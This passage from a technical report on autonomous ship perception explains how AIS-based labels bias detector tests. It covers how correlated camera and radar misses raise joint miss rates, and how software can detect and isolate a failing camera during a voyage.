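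Checking AIS labels by hand still misses most boats without AIS if the check starts from AIS positions. *Enhancing Maritime Domain Awareness using Latent Space Representations* (2026) sampled 3,250 vessels from matched satellite and AIS data, then inspected the image around each reported position. The researchers could correct a wrong position or size, but they discarded images with several vessels, so a boat without AIS had almost no chance of being included.

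AIS can also affect which images developers collect and keep. *Enhancing Maritime Domain Awareness on Inland Waterways* (2025) used hand-labelled satellite images, but the researchers chose scenes from times and places with AIS coverage. Gülsoylu and colleagues used both their detector and AIS to remove images without ships. If both missed the only boat in an image, that image could have been removed too.

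### Testing a detector against AIS

Suppose 100 vessels pass a test camera, and AIS reports only 70 of them because the other 30 have no transponder. A developer compares two detectors, neither of which produces false alarms.

| Measure | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Found among the 70 with AIS | 68 | 63 |
| Found among the 30 without AIS | 12 | 24 |
| Recall, with AIS as ground truth | 97% | 90% |
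| Precision, with AIS as ground truth | 85% | 72% |
| True recall for all 100 | 80% | 87% |
| True recall for the 30 without AIS | 40% | 80% |

A test that treats AIS as ground truth would favour detector A on both measures. The test leaves out the 18 boats that detector A missed and counts the 12 that detector A found as false alarms. Detector B loses even more precision because it finds more of these boats. Raising the threshold to remove the supposed false alarms would make the detector worse at sea.

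Even with complete labels, an overall recall of 80% doesn't show that detector A mostly misses ships that don't transmit AIS. AIS can make up for the detector's two misses among the 70 transmitting ships, but not for its 18 misses among the rest. The camera and AIS together therefore miss 18 ships, three times as many as they would if the detector's misses were independent of whether a ship transmits.

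*Sea-Scan* (Tian, Raj and colleagues, 2026) shows this problem in practice. It used a fibre-optic cable on the seabed between Wales and Dublin to detect ships by their noise. AIS had reported every crossing in the test, and the network found 97.8% of them. The "no vessel" examples were periods when AIS showed no ship within 10 km.

When the team ran the network on all 4,343 of these supposedly empty periods, it flagged 42 as probable vessels. A manual review found tones typical of ship noise. The network could therefore recognise some vessels without AIS, despite training on AIS labels, which is encouraging for boats that resemble transmitting ships. But nobody knows how many other vessels without AIS crossed the cable, so the 97.8% figure does not measure recall on them.

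AIS is more useful as a position reference, because testers can compare the sensor's estimate with a known ship's reported position. The German Aerospace Center (DLR) calls AIS a "pseudo-reference" in *Real-World Marine Radar Datasets for Target Tracking* and supplies it for targets "where available".

### Breaking the link

The most direct remedy is to label a sample of images by hand without looking at AIS, as several teams have done. Holst and colleagues labelled 1,000 images, including moored and partly hidden vessels. These images contain about four vessels or vessel-like objects each, compared with one labelled vessel per image in the pose dataset. Their chosen detector had an mAP50 of 80% for vessels in the foreground, but 59% when the test included the moored and partly hidden ones.

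Hand labels from one place may not be enough. After training on hand-drawn boxes, Gülsoylu and colleagues' detector scored 95% on their own webcam images but 46% on Holst and colleagues' full hand-labelled set, although both sets came from Hamburg.

Human labellers also miss boats. Nielsen and colleagues compared their hand labels with AIS and found four boats that the labeller had overlooked, all more than 1.1 km from the camera. People building a test set can therefore use AIS to add missed boats, as long as they never use it to remove labelled ones. The best detector in the study found 69% of the hand-labelled boats.

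Satellite researchers have combined the two sources on a larger scale. In *xView3-SAR*, Paolo, Lin and colleagues (2022) warn that labels from AIS alone would miss vessels that do not broadcast. For their training labels, they detected radar echoes automatically and used AIS to identify vessels. The 437 validation and test images also had hand labels, and about 46% of the hand-labelled objects had no automatic label. In *Ship Detection in SAR Images with Human-in-the-Loop* (2024), AIS matched only 2,014 of 3,783 labelled ships, partly because the AIS records had gaps.

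Another remedy is to test against a separate reference. In the Norwegian tracking trials, the target boats carried GPS receivers, so their positions were known even if every sensor missed them. Such trials involve only a few boats, however. Shore radar can cover far more traffic, but it may miss the same small boats as the camera.

The results should also give recall separately for vessels with and without AIS. Holst and colleagues did not report this, but it can be roughly calculated from their counts. Their camera detector found 148 of 150 vessels without usable AIS data and all but a few of the other 431, or about 99% of each group. The detector was trained on general photographs, not AIS labels, so there was little reason to expect a gap. The vessels were also moving and mostly within 400 m, so the result is weak evidence about small boats at longer range.

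None of these camera studies trained the same detector once on AIS-selected boxes and once on complete hand labels, then compared recall on boats without AIS. The mechanism is clear, but the size of the effect in camera detectors is unknown. The Danish marina images could be used for this test because they contain nearly 800 hand-labelled sightings of boats without AIS.

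## Estimating how often channels miss the same object

If a ferry's camera and radar each miss 5% of boats, the ferry could overlook anywhere from none to 5% of them, depending on how often the two sensors miss the same boats. A joint miss is an object missed by every channel meant to detect it. The joint miss rate is the figure that matters for safety, and it is much harder to measure than the miss rate of one channel.

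### The joint-miss formula

For each encounter with a boat, write down a 1 if a channel misses the boat and a 0 if it detects it. If p_c and p_r are the miss rates of the camera and the radar, and ρ is the correlation between their two lists of ones and zeros, then

P(both miss) = p_c · p_r + ρ · √(p_c(1 − p_c)) · √(p_r(1 − p_r))

The first term is the joint miss rate if the channels miss objects independently. The square roots are the standard deviations of the two lists. If each channel misses 5% of objects, the joint miss rate is 0.25% under independence and 1.7% with a correlation of 0.3.

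| Correlation | Joint misses if each channel misses 5% | Joint misses if each channel misses 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 0.01% |
| 0.01 | 0.30% | 0.02% |
| 0.1 | 0.73% | 0.11% |
| 0.3 | 1.7% | 0.31% |
| 1 | 5% | 1% |

Correlation increases the joint miss rate by a larger factor when each channel rarely misses. At a correlation of 0.3, the joint miss rate is nearly 7 times the independent figure if each channel misses 5% of objects, and 31 times if each misses 1%. Reducing both channels' miss rates from 5% to 1% would cut joint misses by a factor of 25 if the channels were independent, but only by a factor of about 5 at a correlation of 0.3.

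When two channels each fail very rarely, even a tiny correlation between their failures accounts for most of the chance that both fail together. Weast (2020), in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicles*, imagines a car with two sensing systems, each with a 2 in 100,000 chance of causing a crash. If their failures were independent, the chance of both failing would be 4 in 10 billion, which is 50,000 times lower than for one system alone. With a correlation of 0.01, it would be only about 100 times lower.

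### How conditions create correlation

Channels can be independent in every kind of weather and still be correlated overall. Suppose the camera and the radar each miss 1% of boats in clear weather, which accounts for 95% of encounters, and 50% in bad weather, which accounts for the other 5%. Each channel then misses 3.45% of boats on average, and multiplying the averages gives a joint miss rate of 0.12%. The true rate is

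0.95 × 0.01² + 0.05 × 0.5² = 0.0126, or 1.26%

The true joint miss rate is about 1 in 80, more than ten times the product of the channels' average miss rates, and corresponds to a correlation of 0.34 between their misses. Bad weather causes 99% of the joint misses. A team that tested only in clear weather would measure a joint miss rate of 1 in 10,000.

The effect reverses if the channels have trouble in different conditions. Suppose 5% of encounters are in fog, where the camera misses half the boats and the radar misses 1%. Another 5% are beside a quay, where strong echoes hide half the boats from the radar and the camera misses 1%. In the remaining 90%, each channel misses 1%. Each channel still misses 3.45% of boats on average, but the joint miss rate is now 0.06%, half the rate expected if the misses were independent.

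### The difficulty models

The mathematics behind these examples comes from software engineering. In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program, and a computer compares the results or takes a vote among them. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software Subject to Coincident Errors*, showed why it was unrealistic for engineers to hope that programs written independently would also fail independently.

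Their model gives each input x a difficulty θ(x), the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on it. If two teams work independently, their programs fail independently on any given input. For an input chosen at random, however,

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

where E is the average over inputs and Var is the variance. The variance can't be negative, so the joint failure rate is always at least the independent figure. The two are equal only if every input is equally difficult.

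In *Modelling software design diversity* (2001), Littlewood, Popov and Strigini give an example with five possible inputs, one of which occurs 99% of the time and never causes a failure. A randomly chosen program fails on 0.58% of inputs. If two programs failed independently, both would fail on 0.0034% of inputs, but the true rate is 0.37%, about 110 times higher. Almost all the failures come from two rare inputs that most programs get wrong.

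Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to teams that use different methods, A and B, each with its own difficulty function:

P(both fail) = E[θ_A] · E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be difficult for both methods, and negative if inputs difficult for one tend to be easy for the other. The fog and quay example has a negative covariance. Littlewood and colleagues accept that a negative covariance is possible but see no way to justify assuming it in a real application.

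For a ship, the models' inputs become encounters and their programs become channels. The match is imperfect because the software models average over all the programs that teams might have written, while a ship has one particular camera detector and one particular radar. Littlewood and colleagues extend the reasoning to systems whose channels use different physical principles. Different principles can make physical sensor failures less correlated, but they do not guarantee that design faults in the processing are independent. For example, if the developers tuned both the radar tracker and the camera detector on large ships, both could be poor at finding small boats.

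More diversity can make a majority vote worse. Suppose three channels each miss 10% of boats. If they all miss the same boats, a two-out-of-three vote misses 10%. If each pair of channels misses a different 5% of boats that the third channel detects, the vote misses 15%.

### The Knight–Leveson experiment

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* describes the best-known test of independence, from the mid-1980s. Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities write the same program without discussing it with each other. The program had to decide from simulated radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version passed 200 acceptance tests and then ran on one million random inputs.

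Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If failures had been independent, the individual failure rates would have produced about 127 such inputs. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level.

Some of the mistakes were the same. For example, more than one student forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180° as well as when it is zero. This mistake caused one program to fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did.

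Redundancy still helped on average in the experiment. Littlewood and colleagues report that two-out-of-three systems built from these programs were on average ten times as reliable as single programs, although some were considerably less reliable than some single programs. The result also comes from one small problem. People have started to experiment with many versions again now that language models have made programs easy to write, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026).

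### The beta factor

Reliability engineers often use a simpler model. The beta factor, β, is the share of a component's failures that come from a common cause and disable all the redundant components at once. The remaining failures are independent, so for two channels with the same miss rate p,

P(both miss) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

With 5% misses each and a β of 0.3, the joint miss rate is 1.6%, close to the 1.7% for a correlation of 0.3.

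β is hard to choose. Values of 1 to 10% are typical for hardware, where the common cause might be overheating or a maintenance error. In the weather example, a β of 5% would give a joint miss rate of 0.28%, less than a quarter of the true 1.26%. β would have to be 35% to match the true rate. A single β also doesn't show that nearly all the joint misses occur in bad weather.

### Measured correlations between neural networks

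In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) measured how often neural networks make errors on the same images. They trained pairs of small networks to classify handwritten letters or small photographs.

When both networks learned from the same images, the correlation between their errors was 0.71 for letters and about 0.74 for photographs. Training them on separate images reduced the correlations to about 0.58 and 0.65. Changing one network's design or starting values made almost no difference.

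The team also tried penalising the networks during training for making the same errors. On letters, this could lower the correlation to below 0.3, but average accuracy fell from 91% to about 72%. A milder penalty left the correlation at around 0.5 and improved the pair's combined accuracy by almost one percentage point.

Different views of the same object helped more. Five networks each classified a three-dimensional digit from a different angle, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.24. All five were still wrong on about 3% of the digits. Given their individual accuracies, that figure would have been only about 0.1% if their errors had been independent.

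These figures are weak evidence about ships because the networks were small, the images were simple, and the errors were wrong labels rather than missed boats. Gottschalk and colleagues write that their findings do not directly apply to physically different sensors such as cameras and radar. But the results suggest that a second camera network trained on the same images would add little protection, even with a different design.

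### Boats with satellite receivers

The most direct way to measure joint misses at sea is to send boats carrying GNSS receivers past the ship, as in the Norwegian trials, and count how often all the sensors miss the same boat at the same time.

The main bias comes from the choice of boats and weather. Trial teams use a few boats they can borrow, and they usually sail when it is safe. In the test near Oslo, even the kayak carried a radar reflector. A hundred passes by one boat also provide little evidence about other types of hull.

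The team also has to define a miss before the trial. Brief gaps in detection often do little harm, so the team could count a miss only if the channel had no track on the boat three minutes before the closest point of approach.

The Autoferry dataset has the data needed for a first estimate of how often sensors miss the same boat, because it lists each sensor's detections separately and gives the target boats' true positions. Its web page does not report these joint misses, but a researcher could calculate them after choosing a rule for matching camera bearings to boats.

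The result would be very uncertain because nine scenarios with two targets each give only 18 passes, by only three different boats. Even if the 18 passes were independent and had no joint misses, the 95% upper confidence bound on the joint miss rate would be about 15%. Some scenarios also hide boats deliberately, so the rate would not be representative of ordinary traffic.

None of the ship trials discussed so far reports how often a camera and a radar missed the same boat. The closest figure comes from the Hamburg pose dataset, where 2 of the 581 hand-checked vessels had no usable AIS data and were also missed by the camera detector. That study did not use radar.

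### Estimating misses from the overlap

Without reference boats, a developer can try to estimate the number of missed objects from the overlap between two channels. Biologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to estimate the size of animal populations. They mark the animals they catch, release them, and see how many of the next catch are already marked.

For a ship, let n_c be the number of boats the camera finds, n_r the number the radar finds, and m the number both find. If the channels are independent, the radar should find the same share of the camera's boats as of all boats, so the estimated total is

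N ≈ n_c · n_r / m

Subtracting the number of boats that at least one channel found from the estimated total gives an estimate of how many both missed. The table shows the result for 10,000 boats when each channel misses 5%.

| | Independent | Correlation of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Found by both | 9,025 | 9,168 |
| Found by the camera only | 475 | 332 |
| Found by the radar only | 475 | 332 |
| Actually missed by both | 25 | 168 |
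| Estimated as missed by both | 25 | 12 |

Positive dependence raises the true number of joint misses from 25 to 168 but lowers the method's estimate from 25 to 12. The channels tend to find the same boats, which makes the overlap m larger, and a larger m lowers the formula's estimate of how many boats are left to find. The data also contain no trace of boats that neither sensor could ever detect.

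False alarms and matching errors shift the estimate in the opposite direction from dependence between channels. A wave reported only by the radar looks like a boat that the camera missed. If the software fails to match a camera box to the right radar track, one boat is counted as two, each apparently found by a single channel. These errors could partly cancel the effect of dependence, but the cancellation isn't reliable.

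Separating the data by weather makes the overlap method more accurate. In the earlier example, the method estimates 5 joint misses when applied to 10,000 encounters together, but there are really 126. Applied to clear and bad weather separately, it gives the correct total, because the channels are independent within each. But this works only for causes the developer has recorded. If small wooden boats are difficult for both sensors, the developer also has to separate the data by type of boat, and the two sensors together may have found few of them.

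A third source, such as an observer on shore, can reveal some of the missed boats and make it possible to estimate the dependence between pairs of sources. The estimate still requires assuming that no boat is difficult for all three to detect.

### Estimating reliability without a reference

Berk, Schubert and colleagues (2018) describe a more general method for automated cars in *Absicherung der Umfeldwahrnehmung von hoch- und vollautomatisierten Fahrzeugen*. It treats whether an object is present as unknown. The software records how often each combination of sensors reports something, then finds the detection rates, false-alarm rates and dependence between sensors that best fit those frequencies. Unlike the simple overlap method, this allows for false alarms and can include correlated errors.

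The estimates are correct only if the assumed form of dependence is right. In *Reliability Assessment of Safety-Critical Sensor Information* (2019), Berk, Schubert and colleagues recovered the correct reliabilities from synthetic data when the statistical model was adequate. They say the main challenge is checking the model without reference data.

Tests on other data gave mixed results. Kryda, Berk and colleagues (2021), in *Validating an Approach to Assess Sensor Perception Reliabilities Without Ground Truth*, compared the estimates with values based on labelled data and found the same order of magnitude but not an exact match. *Redundant Sensor-Based Perception Sensor Reliability Estimation from Field Tests without Reference Truth* (2023) reported close estimates on recordings from Waymo cars, but the results depended on the parameters chosen.

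A ship with only a camera and a radar cannot estimate how dependent their errors are from their reports alone. Two channels can produce four combinations of reports, whose frequencies provide three independent numbers. Even if the channels err independently, there are five unknowns: how often a boat is present, plus a detection rate and a false-alarm rate for each channel. Three channels provide seven numbers for seven unknowns, which leaves nothing to estimate the dependence from. The method therefore needs more than three channels or further assumptions. AIS cannot serve as an extra channel for boats that do not transmit.

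Berk and colleagues expect sensors that work on different physical principles to have only weakly dependent errors. This is plausible, but they leave measuring this dependence to future research.

### How many encounters a test needs

A developer can avoid modelling the dependence by counting joint misses directly. If the true joint miss rate is p, the probability of seeing none in N independent encounters is (1 − p)^N. To support a rate below p at 95% confidence, this probability must be no more than 5%:

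N ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

For a rate below 1 in 10,000, this gives the roughly 30,000 encounters mentioned earlier, with no joint misses. If one joint miss occurs, the developer needs about 47,000 in total.

A system that only just meets the target will usually fail this test. If the true rate is 1 in 20,000, half the allowed rate, the chance of no joint miss in 30,000 encounters is only 22%. At 1 in 100,000, the chance is 74%.

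The encounters also have to be independent and representative. Thirty thousand images of one passing boat count as roughly one encounter, and meeting the same fishing boat every morning adds less evidence than meeting a different boat each time. If 5% of the ferry's real encounters happen in bad weather, about 1,500 of the 30,000 should too. A ferry that meets 20 boats a day would need more than four years to collect 30,000 encounters, and retraining the camera detector during that time could change the rate being measured.

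Testing each channel separately saves little testing overall, because the developer must also show that the correlation between their misses is very low. About 370 encounters per channel are enough to support a miss rate below 1% for both at a combined confidence of 95%. But by the formula of Gottschalk and colleagues, showing that the correlation is no more than 0.01 takes about 27,000 encounters, even if the true correlation is zero. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli likewise conclude that experiments cannot justify assuming independence for software that must be extremely reliable.

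Disproving independence takes far less data than proving it. If two channels each miss 5% of boats, we would expect fewer than one joint miss in 300 encounters if their misses are independent, and about five if the misses have a correlation of 0.3. A few hundred encounters with reference boats, including some in rough seas, could therefore reveal a serious dependence before anyone spends years trying to prove independence.

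## Detecting camera failure during a voyage

When a ferry's radar tracks a motorboat that the camera detector misses, the software only has to decide whether to slow down or turn for that boat. If the detector also misses the next three boats, the lens may be coated with salt or the detector may have stopped working properly. One miss is weak evidence of either problem, so the software has to record the camera's performance across many objects.

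Fusion does not automatically detect camera failure. Possenti and colleagues point out that methods that give a degraded sensor less weight can mask the problem without identifying the faulty sensor. The detector's confidence scores are not enough either. *TRIM* (2026), a study of lidar detectors for cars, notes that a missed object may leave no candidate box to score. Designers can instead use consistency checks, which test during the voyage whether one channel's output matches the prediction from another.

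### Expected visibility

A miss is evidence of camera failure only if a working camera would probably have detected the object. Expected visibility is the probability that a working camera detector would report a particular object, given its size, range and direction, the light and weather, and anything blocking the view. It is zero for a buoy hidden behind a moored ship.

If v is the expected visibility and w is the probability that a failed camera would still report the object, a miss multiplies the odds of camera failure by

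(1 − w) / (1 − v)

For a boat in clear view, with v = 0.9 and w = 0.4, the factor is 6, and four such misses multiply the odds by 1,296. For a small boat 2 km away in fog, v might be 0.1 and w 0.05, so four misses multiply the odds by only 1.24. Software that ignored the fog would soon flag a healthy camera as broken. The ship should still rely less on its camera in fog, although cleaning the lens would not help.

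Expected visibility is as hard to know as the detection probabilities that trackers need. *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling* (2026) describes a method that could help by estimating a detector's current hit rate from a single unlabelled image. Developers first alter labelled images, run the unchanged detector on them and record its results at different thresholds. They then train a monitor to predict those results from the detector's internal response.

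This could work well as a separate alarm, but it would be a poor source of expected visibility for a consistency check. Salt on the lens would lower the estimated hit rate, so the software would treat the resulting misses as expected. Expected visibility should therefore come mainly from information outside the camera, such as the sun's position and fog sensor readings.

### Three consistency checks

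The first check uses the bearing residual, which is the camera's bearing to a vessel minus the bearing from radar or AIS. Liu and colleagues' NavEYE already compares bearings to match camera boxes to ships, so recording the residual would take little extra work. With the *Megastar* camera's error of 0.43° and a radar error of 1°, a single residual has a standard deviation of about 1.1°. A 1° twist in the camera is therefore hard to detect from one vessel. Averaging the residuals from 16 vessels reduces the standard deviation to 0.27° and makes the twist easy to detect, if the errors are independent and the installers have already corrected any constant radar offset.

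Residuals can also help to separate a twisted mount from a timing error. If ω is the ship's turn rate in degrees per second, the software can fit

residual ≈ a + bω

where a is the misalignment in degrees and b is the time difference in seconds. (The signs depend on the convention.) The ship has to turn at different rates for the software to tell them apart.

A camera can correctly place every vessel it detects and still miss half the traffic, so the second check measures the share of radar-confirmed vessels in view that the camera reports. The radar must establish its tracks without the camera's help, because otherwise the vessels that the camera misses are less likely to be counted. False radar tracks raise the apparent miss rate. If 5% of the tracks are false, a camera that misses 10% of real vessels appears to miss 14.5%.

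This check can also catch a camera that has turned too far for the residual check to detect. If the software pairs detections only when they are within 3° of each other and the camera has turned by 5°, the software finds few correct pairs, so it has few useful residuals and the camera appears to miss nearly every vessel.

The third check measures the share of charted objects, such as buoys and beacons, that the camera reports when they should be visible. It works even when no other vessels are nearby, but only if the detector does not receive the chart as input. A buoy that has drifted from its charted position can also look like a camera miss. None of the chart studies discussed earlier tested this share as a failure alarm.

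### A sequential test

A sequential test updates the evidence after each vessel the camera should see, and stops when the evidence is strong enough to declare the camera healthy or failed. Suppose a healthy camera misses 10% of these vessels and a failed camera misses 60%. The designers want at most a 0.1% chance of declaring a healthy camera failed and at most a 1% chance of declaring a failed camera healthy.

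The test starts with a score of 1. Each miss multiplies it by 0.6 / 0.1 = 6, and each detection multiplies it by 0.4 / 0.9 = 0.44. The standard approximate limits are

- raise the alarm at 0.99 / 0.001 = 990
- declare the camera healthy at 0.01 / 0.999 ≈ 0.01

| Results for successive vessels | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 3 misses | 216 | Continue |
| 4 misses | 1,296 | Alarm |
| 3 misses, 1 detection, 1 miss | 576 | Continue |
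| 3 misses, 1 detection, 2 misses | 3,456 | Alarm |
| 6 detections | 0.008 | Healthy |

Four consecutive misses raise the alarm, but a camera that has partly failed has only a 13% chance of missing the first four vessels. On average, the alarm comes after nine or ten vessels, or about half a day for a ferry that meets 20 boats a day. If the camera misses every vessel, the alarm comes after four.

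The test has to continue throughout the voyage because the camera can fail at any time. If the camera fails just after five detections, the score is so low that it takes seven consecutive misses to raise the alarm. Designers can avoid this delay by never letting the score fall below 1, so that four are always enough. This produces more false alarms, but they would still be at least 990 vessels apart on average if the assumed miss rates are correct and the results are independent.

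Buoys may provide weaker evidence than vessels. The winning method in the MaCVi 2026 competition missed 31% of visible charted buoys. If a healthy camera missed 30% of buoys and a failed one missed 60%, each miss would only double the score, and it would take ten misses in a row to trigger the alarm.

### Why video frames do not count separately

As in a tracker, repeated misses of one unfamiliar boat add little evidence. At 10 images a second, a test that counted each frame could report a camera failure after 0.4 seconds of missing a single boat. It would also report a healthy camera after six frames of one easily recognised ferry.

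Whether repeated errors are independent depends on their cause. *The missing link* (2021), a paper on safety cases for automated driving, gives the example of a sensor that puts an oncoming car in the wrong place. Errors caused by rain or snow can be treated as independent once the analysis accounts for the weather, but errors caused by the car's reflective surface cannot, because the surface stays the same.

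*Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (Motro and Ghosh, 2019) gives an example from road traffic. Three missed detections in a row cut a tracked car's existence probability from 99.9% to 11% if the tracker treats the misses as independent, but only to 87.5% if it allows for misses that persist.

One way to use repeated frames is to treat them as partly independent. *Modelling Observation Correlations for Active Exploration and Robust Object Detection* (2014) does this by mixing an independent model with one that depends on earlier observations. If, for example, 80% of frames repeat the previous result, a second miss of the same boat multiplies the camera-failure score by 0.92 / 0.82 = 1.12, instead of by 6 as it would if the frames were fully independent. A simpler rule is to record one result per vessel, such as whether the camera established a track before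 the vessel came within 500 m.

### When normal performance changes

The normal miss rate also changes during a voyage, as the light and traffic change. *Cyber-resilience for marine navigation by information fusion and change detection* deals with a similar problem in monitoring satellite positioning (GNSS) in Denmark. The software estimates the ship's position by matching radar echoes of the shoreline to the chart, and measures how far this is from the GNSS position. This distance varies even when GNSS works properly, because the shape of the shoreline and the accuracy of the chart vary. A fixed description of normal behaviour would therefore cause false alarms.

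The Danish team instead compared the distances in two moving time windows, 9 and 18 minutes long with a 10-minute gap between them. They used radar data from sea trials and added a simulated GNSS error that grew by 20 m a minute. In one case, a test that assumed a normal distribution detected the error after 9 minutes, when it had reached 180 m. A test that estimated the distribution from the data detected it after 5.8 minutes, at 116 m. The team ran 1,000 simulations with different starting times, but they also used such simulations to choose the settings, so detection could be slower on a new voyage.

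The alarm threshold was set for one false alarm a year. With a new position about every 5 seconds, this allows a false-alarm probability of 1.6 in 10 million per test. Confirming such a low rate directly would take years of fault-free recordings.

Comparing two moving windows of data could help a camera monitor adapt to gradual changes in conditions, but it could also hide gradual failure. If salt builds up on the lens over several hours, both windows contain data from a deteriorating camera and may differ little. The monitor should therefore also compare recent performance with a fixed reference, such as results recorded with a clean lens.

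### Finding the faulty channel

If the camera and radar disagree, the software knows only that at least one is wrong, or that the check itself has failed. Fault isolation means working out which channel is responsible. Antonante, Spivak and Carlone (2020), in *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems*, apply a theorem from the study of faulty computer processors. To guarantee that the software can identify up to t faulty modules, the system needs at least

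n = 2t + 1

modules, so identifying one fault takes three. The modules also need enough checks between them. Five modules could in principle identify two faults, but if each is checked by only one other, they can identify only one.

For a ship that transmits AIS, the comparisons between three channels point to the likely fault:

| Camera and radar | Camera and AIS | Radar and AIS | Likely fault, if there is only one |
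|---|---|---|---|
| Disagree | Disagree | Agree | Camera |
| Disagree | Agree | Disagree | Radar |
| Agree | Disagree | Disagree | AIS |

This reasoning can fail when sensors share an input. If the ferry's gyrocompass is wrong, the camera and radar bearings shift together and both disagree with AIS, so the table wrongly lists AIS as the faulty source. The software therefore has to treat the compass and the ferry's own GNSS position as possible sources of error too.

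Only the camera and radar can detect a boat without AIS, but a physical model can help when they disagree. If a radar echo moves steadily at 12 knots for two minutes and the camera detects nothing there, the echo is unlikely to be a wave, and the camera has more likely missed a boat. If the motion sensor shows the ferry rolling while the horizon in the image stays still, the image has probably frozen. Checking the camera against ships that have AIS can also reveal a general camera failure before the ferry meets a boat without it.

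*Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) tested fault isolation on a simulated car with lidar, a camera and radar. It used 18 checks between the sensors and the fused result, comparing objects only where both sensors could see. The best overall method correctly classified 93.3% of possible faults as active or inactive, but most were inactive, which makes a high score easier to achieve. Its reported recall was 67%, so it missed about a third of the active faults.

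A much simpler rule scored 92.4%. It used a fixed ranking of the sources by reliability, with radar first and the camera last, and always attributed the fault to the lower-ranked source. On a ship, this rule would attribute the fault to the camera whenever the camera detected a wooden boat that the radar had lost among the waves.

The theoretical guarantee also depends on how reliable the checks are. The car's system can identify any five faults if every check reliably detects a fault in either source, but only three if a check can miss a conflict when both sources fail. If a check can pass despite any fault, there is no guarantee.

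### Failures that raise no alarm

In empty water, there are no other vessels or charted objects to compare with the camera's detections. A ferry could make a six-hour crossing with a failed detector, and the crew might not discover the problem until they met a boat. The display should therefore show when the camera last passed a check, and the crew can test the camera against known objects before leaving port. A frozen-image check still works in empty water, but it does not show that the detector would recognise a boat.

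The checks also raise no alarm when both channels miss the same object. In a simulation by Antonante and colleagues, a car approached a deer that its camera failed to detect. The radar detected the deer, and the monitor raised the alarm 7.19 seconds before the collision, more than the 1.4 seconds the car needed to brake to a stop. The deer then left the radar's field of view. For a few metres the camera and lidar both missed it, and the alarm stopped.

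Checking the camera only against radar-confirmed vessels can overstate its detection rate. In the earlier example of 10,000 boats, with a correlation of 0.3 between camera and radar misses, the camera finds 96.5% of the boats that radar detects but only 66% of those that radar misses.

Failures that affect only rare boats also take a long time to detect. Suppose the camera stops detecting low wooden boats, which make up 2% of radar-confirmed vessels, and continues to miss 10% of the others. Its overall miss rate rises only from 10% to 11.8%. Even a test designed to detect this small change would need about 4,000 vessels on average, or 200 days at 20 a day. A separate test for wooden boats could raise the alarm after four of them, in about ten days. But the radar would have to detect these boats, and the software would have to recognise their type without the camera.

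### What the ship can do after an alarm

The tracker should immediately stop treating the camera as healthy. In the earlier example of a radar echo with no camera detection, the boat's existence probability was 0.79. Lowering the camera's assumed detection probability from 0.8 to 0.4 raises the existence probability to 0.92, above the 0.9 reporting threshold.

The ship can then slow down to suit what the remaining channels can detect. Suppose the radar can detect small boats only 200 m away in the current sea. A ferry that takes 10 seconds to react and then slows by 0.1 m/s each second needs about 250 m to stop from 12 knots, but only 80 m from 6 knots. At 12 knots, it could not stop before reaching a small, stationary boat that only the radar might detect.

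Wider safety margins also help protect against errors in the position of a tracked ship, but not against a boat that no channel detects. For the ship at 2 km in the earlier example, losing the camera's bearing increases the sideways error from 14 m to 35 m, so a margin of three standard deviations would grow from about 41 m to 105 m.

A remote operator can take over if there is enough time and the images are usable. If the detector software has failed, the operator may still see boats clearly in the video. If salt covers the lens, the operator has the same poor view as the detector and needs another camera or a lookout on board.

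Reacting strongly to every fault could make the ship impractical to operate. *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles* (Antonante, Veer and colleagues, 2023) makes this argument for cars. Its method compares the risk of the planned route in the scene the car perceives with the risk of the same route in a plausible scene that includes the missing object. In 100 simulated failures, the method's F1 score for identifying dangerous ones was twice that of the best baseline. A ferry could respond less strongly to a missed boat moving away astern than to one ahead. But the method assumes that at least one part of the system has perceived the scene correctly, so the ferry still needs to travel at a speed that is safe even if every channel might miss a boat.

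Stopping is appropriate if the remaining channels cannot support a safe speed and nobody can take over. The ferry needs a suitable place to stop, because a stopped vessel can drift or block a narrow waterway. If the radar still works well, continuing slowly to the nearest berth may be safer. After the crew cleans or repairs the camera, it should pass a new test, such as detecting six different vessels in a row, before the software restores its normal weight.

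## What trials and voyages have shown

Closed-loop trials, in which the tracker's output steers the vessel, can show how a ship responds to a late or false track. Researchers have run several, and four Japanese ships now navigate autonomously in commercial service. These vessels have avoided a lot of traffic, but none of the results below shows how many boats a camera detector missed or how many of those the radar found.

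### Steering by radar and AIS

In *Autonomous Marine Collision Avoidance With Sensor Fusion of AIS and Radar*, Hem, Brekke and colleagues (2024) tested trackers on a 6-metre autonomous boat with a radar and an AIS antenna, using two other vessels as targets. The tracker sent its estimates to the collision-avoidance software without further processing, and the boat completed the scenarios safely.

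This was an advance on simpler trackers. Kufoalor, Wilthil and colleagues had earlier used radar alone in *Autonomous COLREGs-Compliant Decision Making using Maritime Radar Tracking and Model Predictive Control*, and needed special strategies for uncertain, false and lost tracks. Hem's doctoral thesis, *Maritime Target Tracking with Exteroceptive Sensors and Target-Provided Information* (2024), reports that the new trackers solved problems that previous ones had in similar situations. It also presents a method for checking AIS messages against the ship's own sensors before the software relies on them. A second type of tracker also passed a closed-loop test, as Hem, Baerveldt and Brekke report in *PMBM Filtering With Fusion of Target-Provided and Exteroceptive Measurements* (2024).

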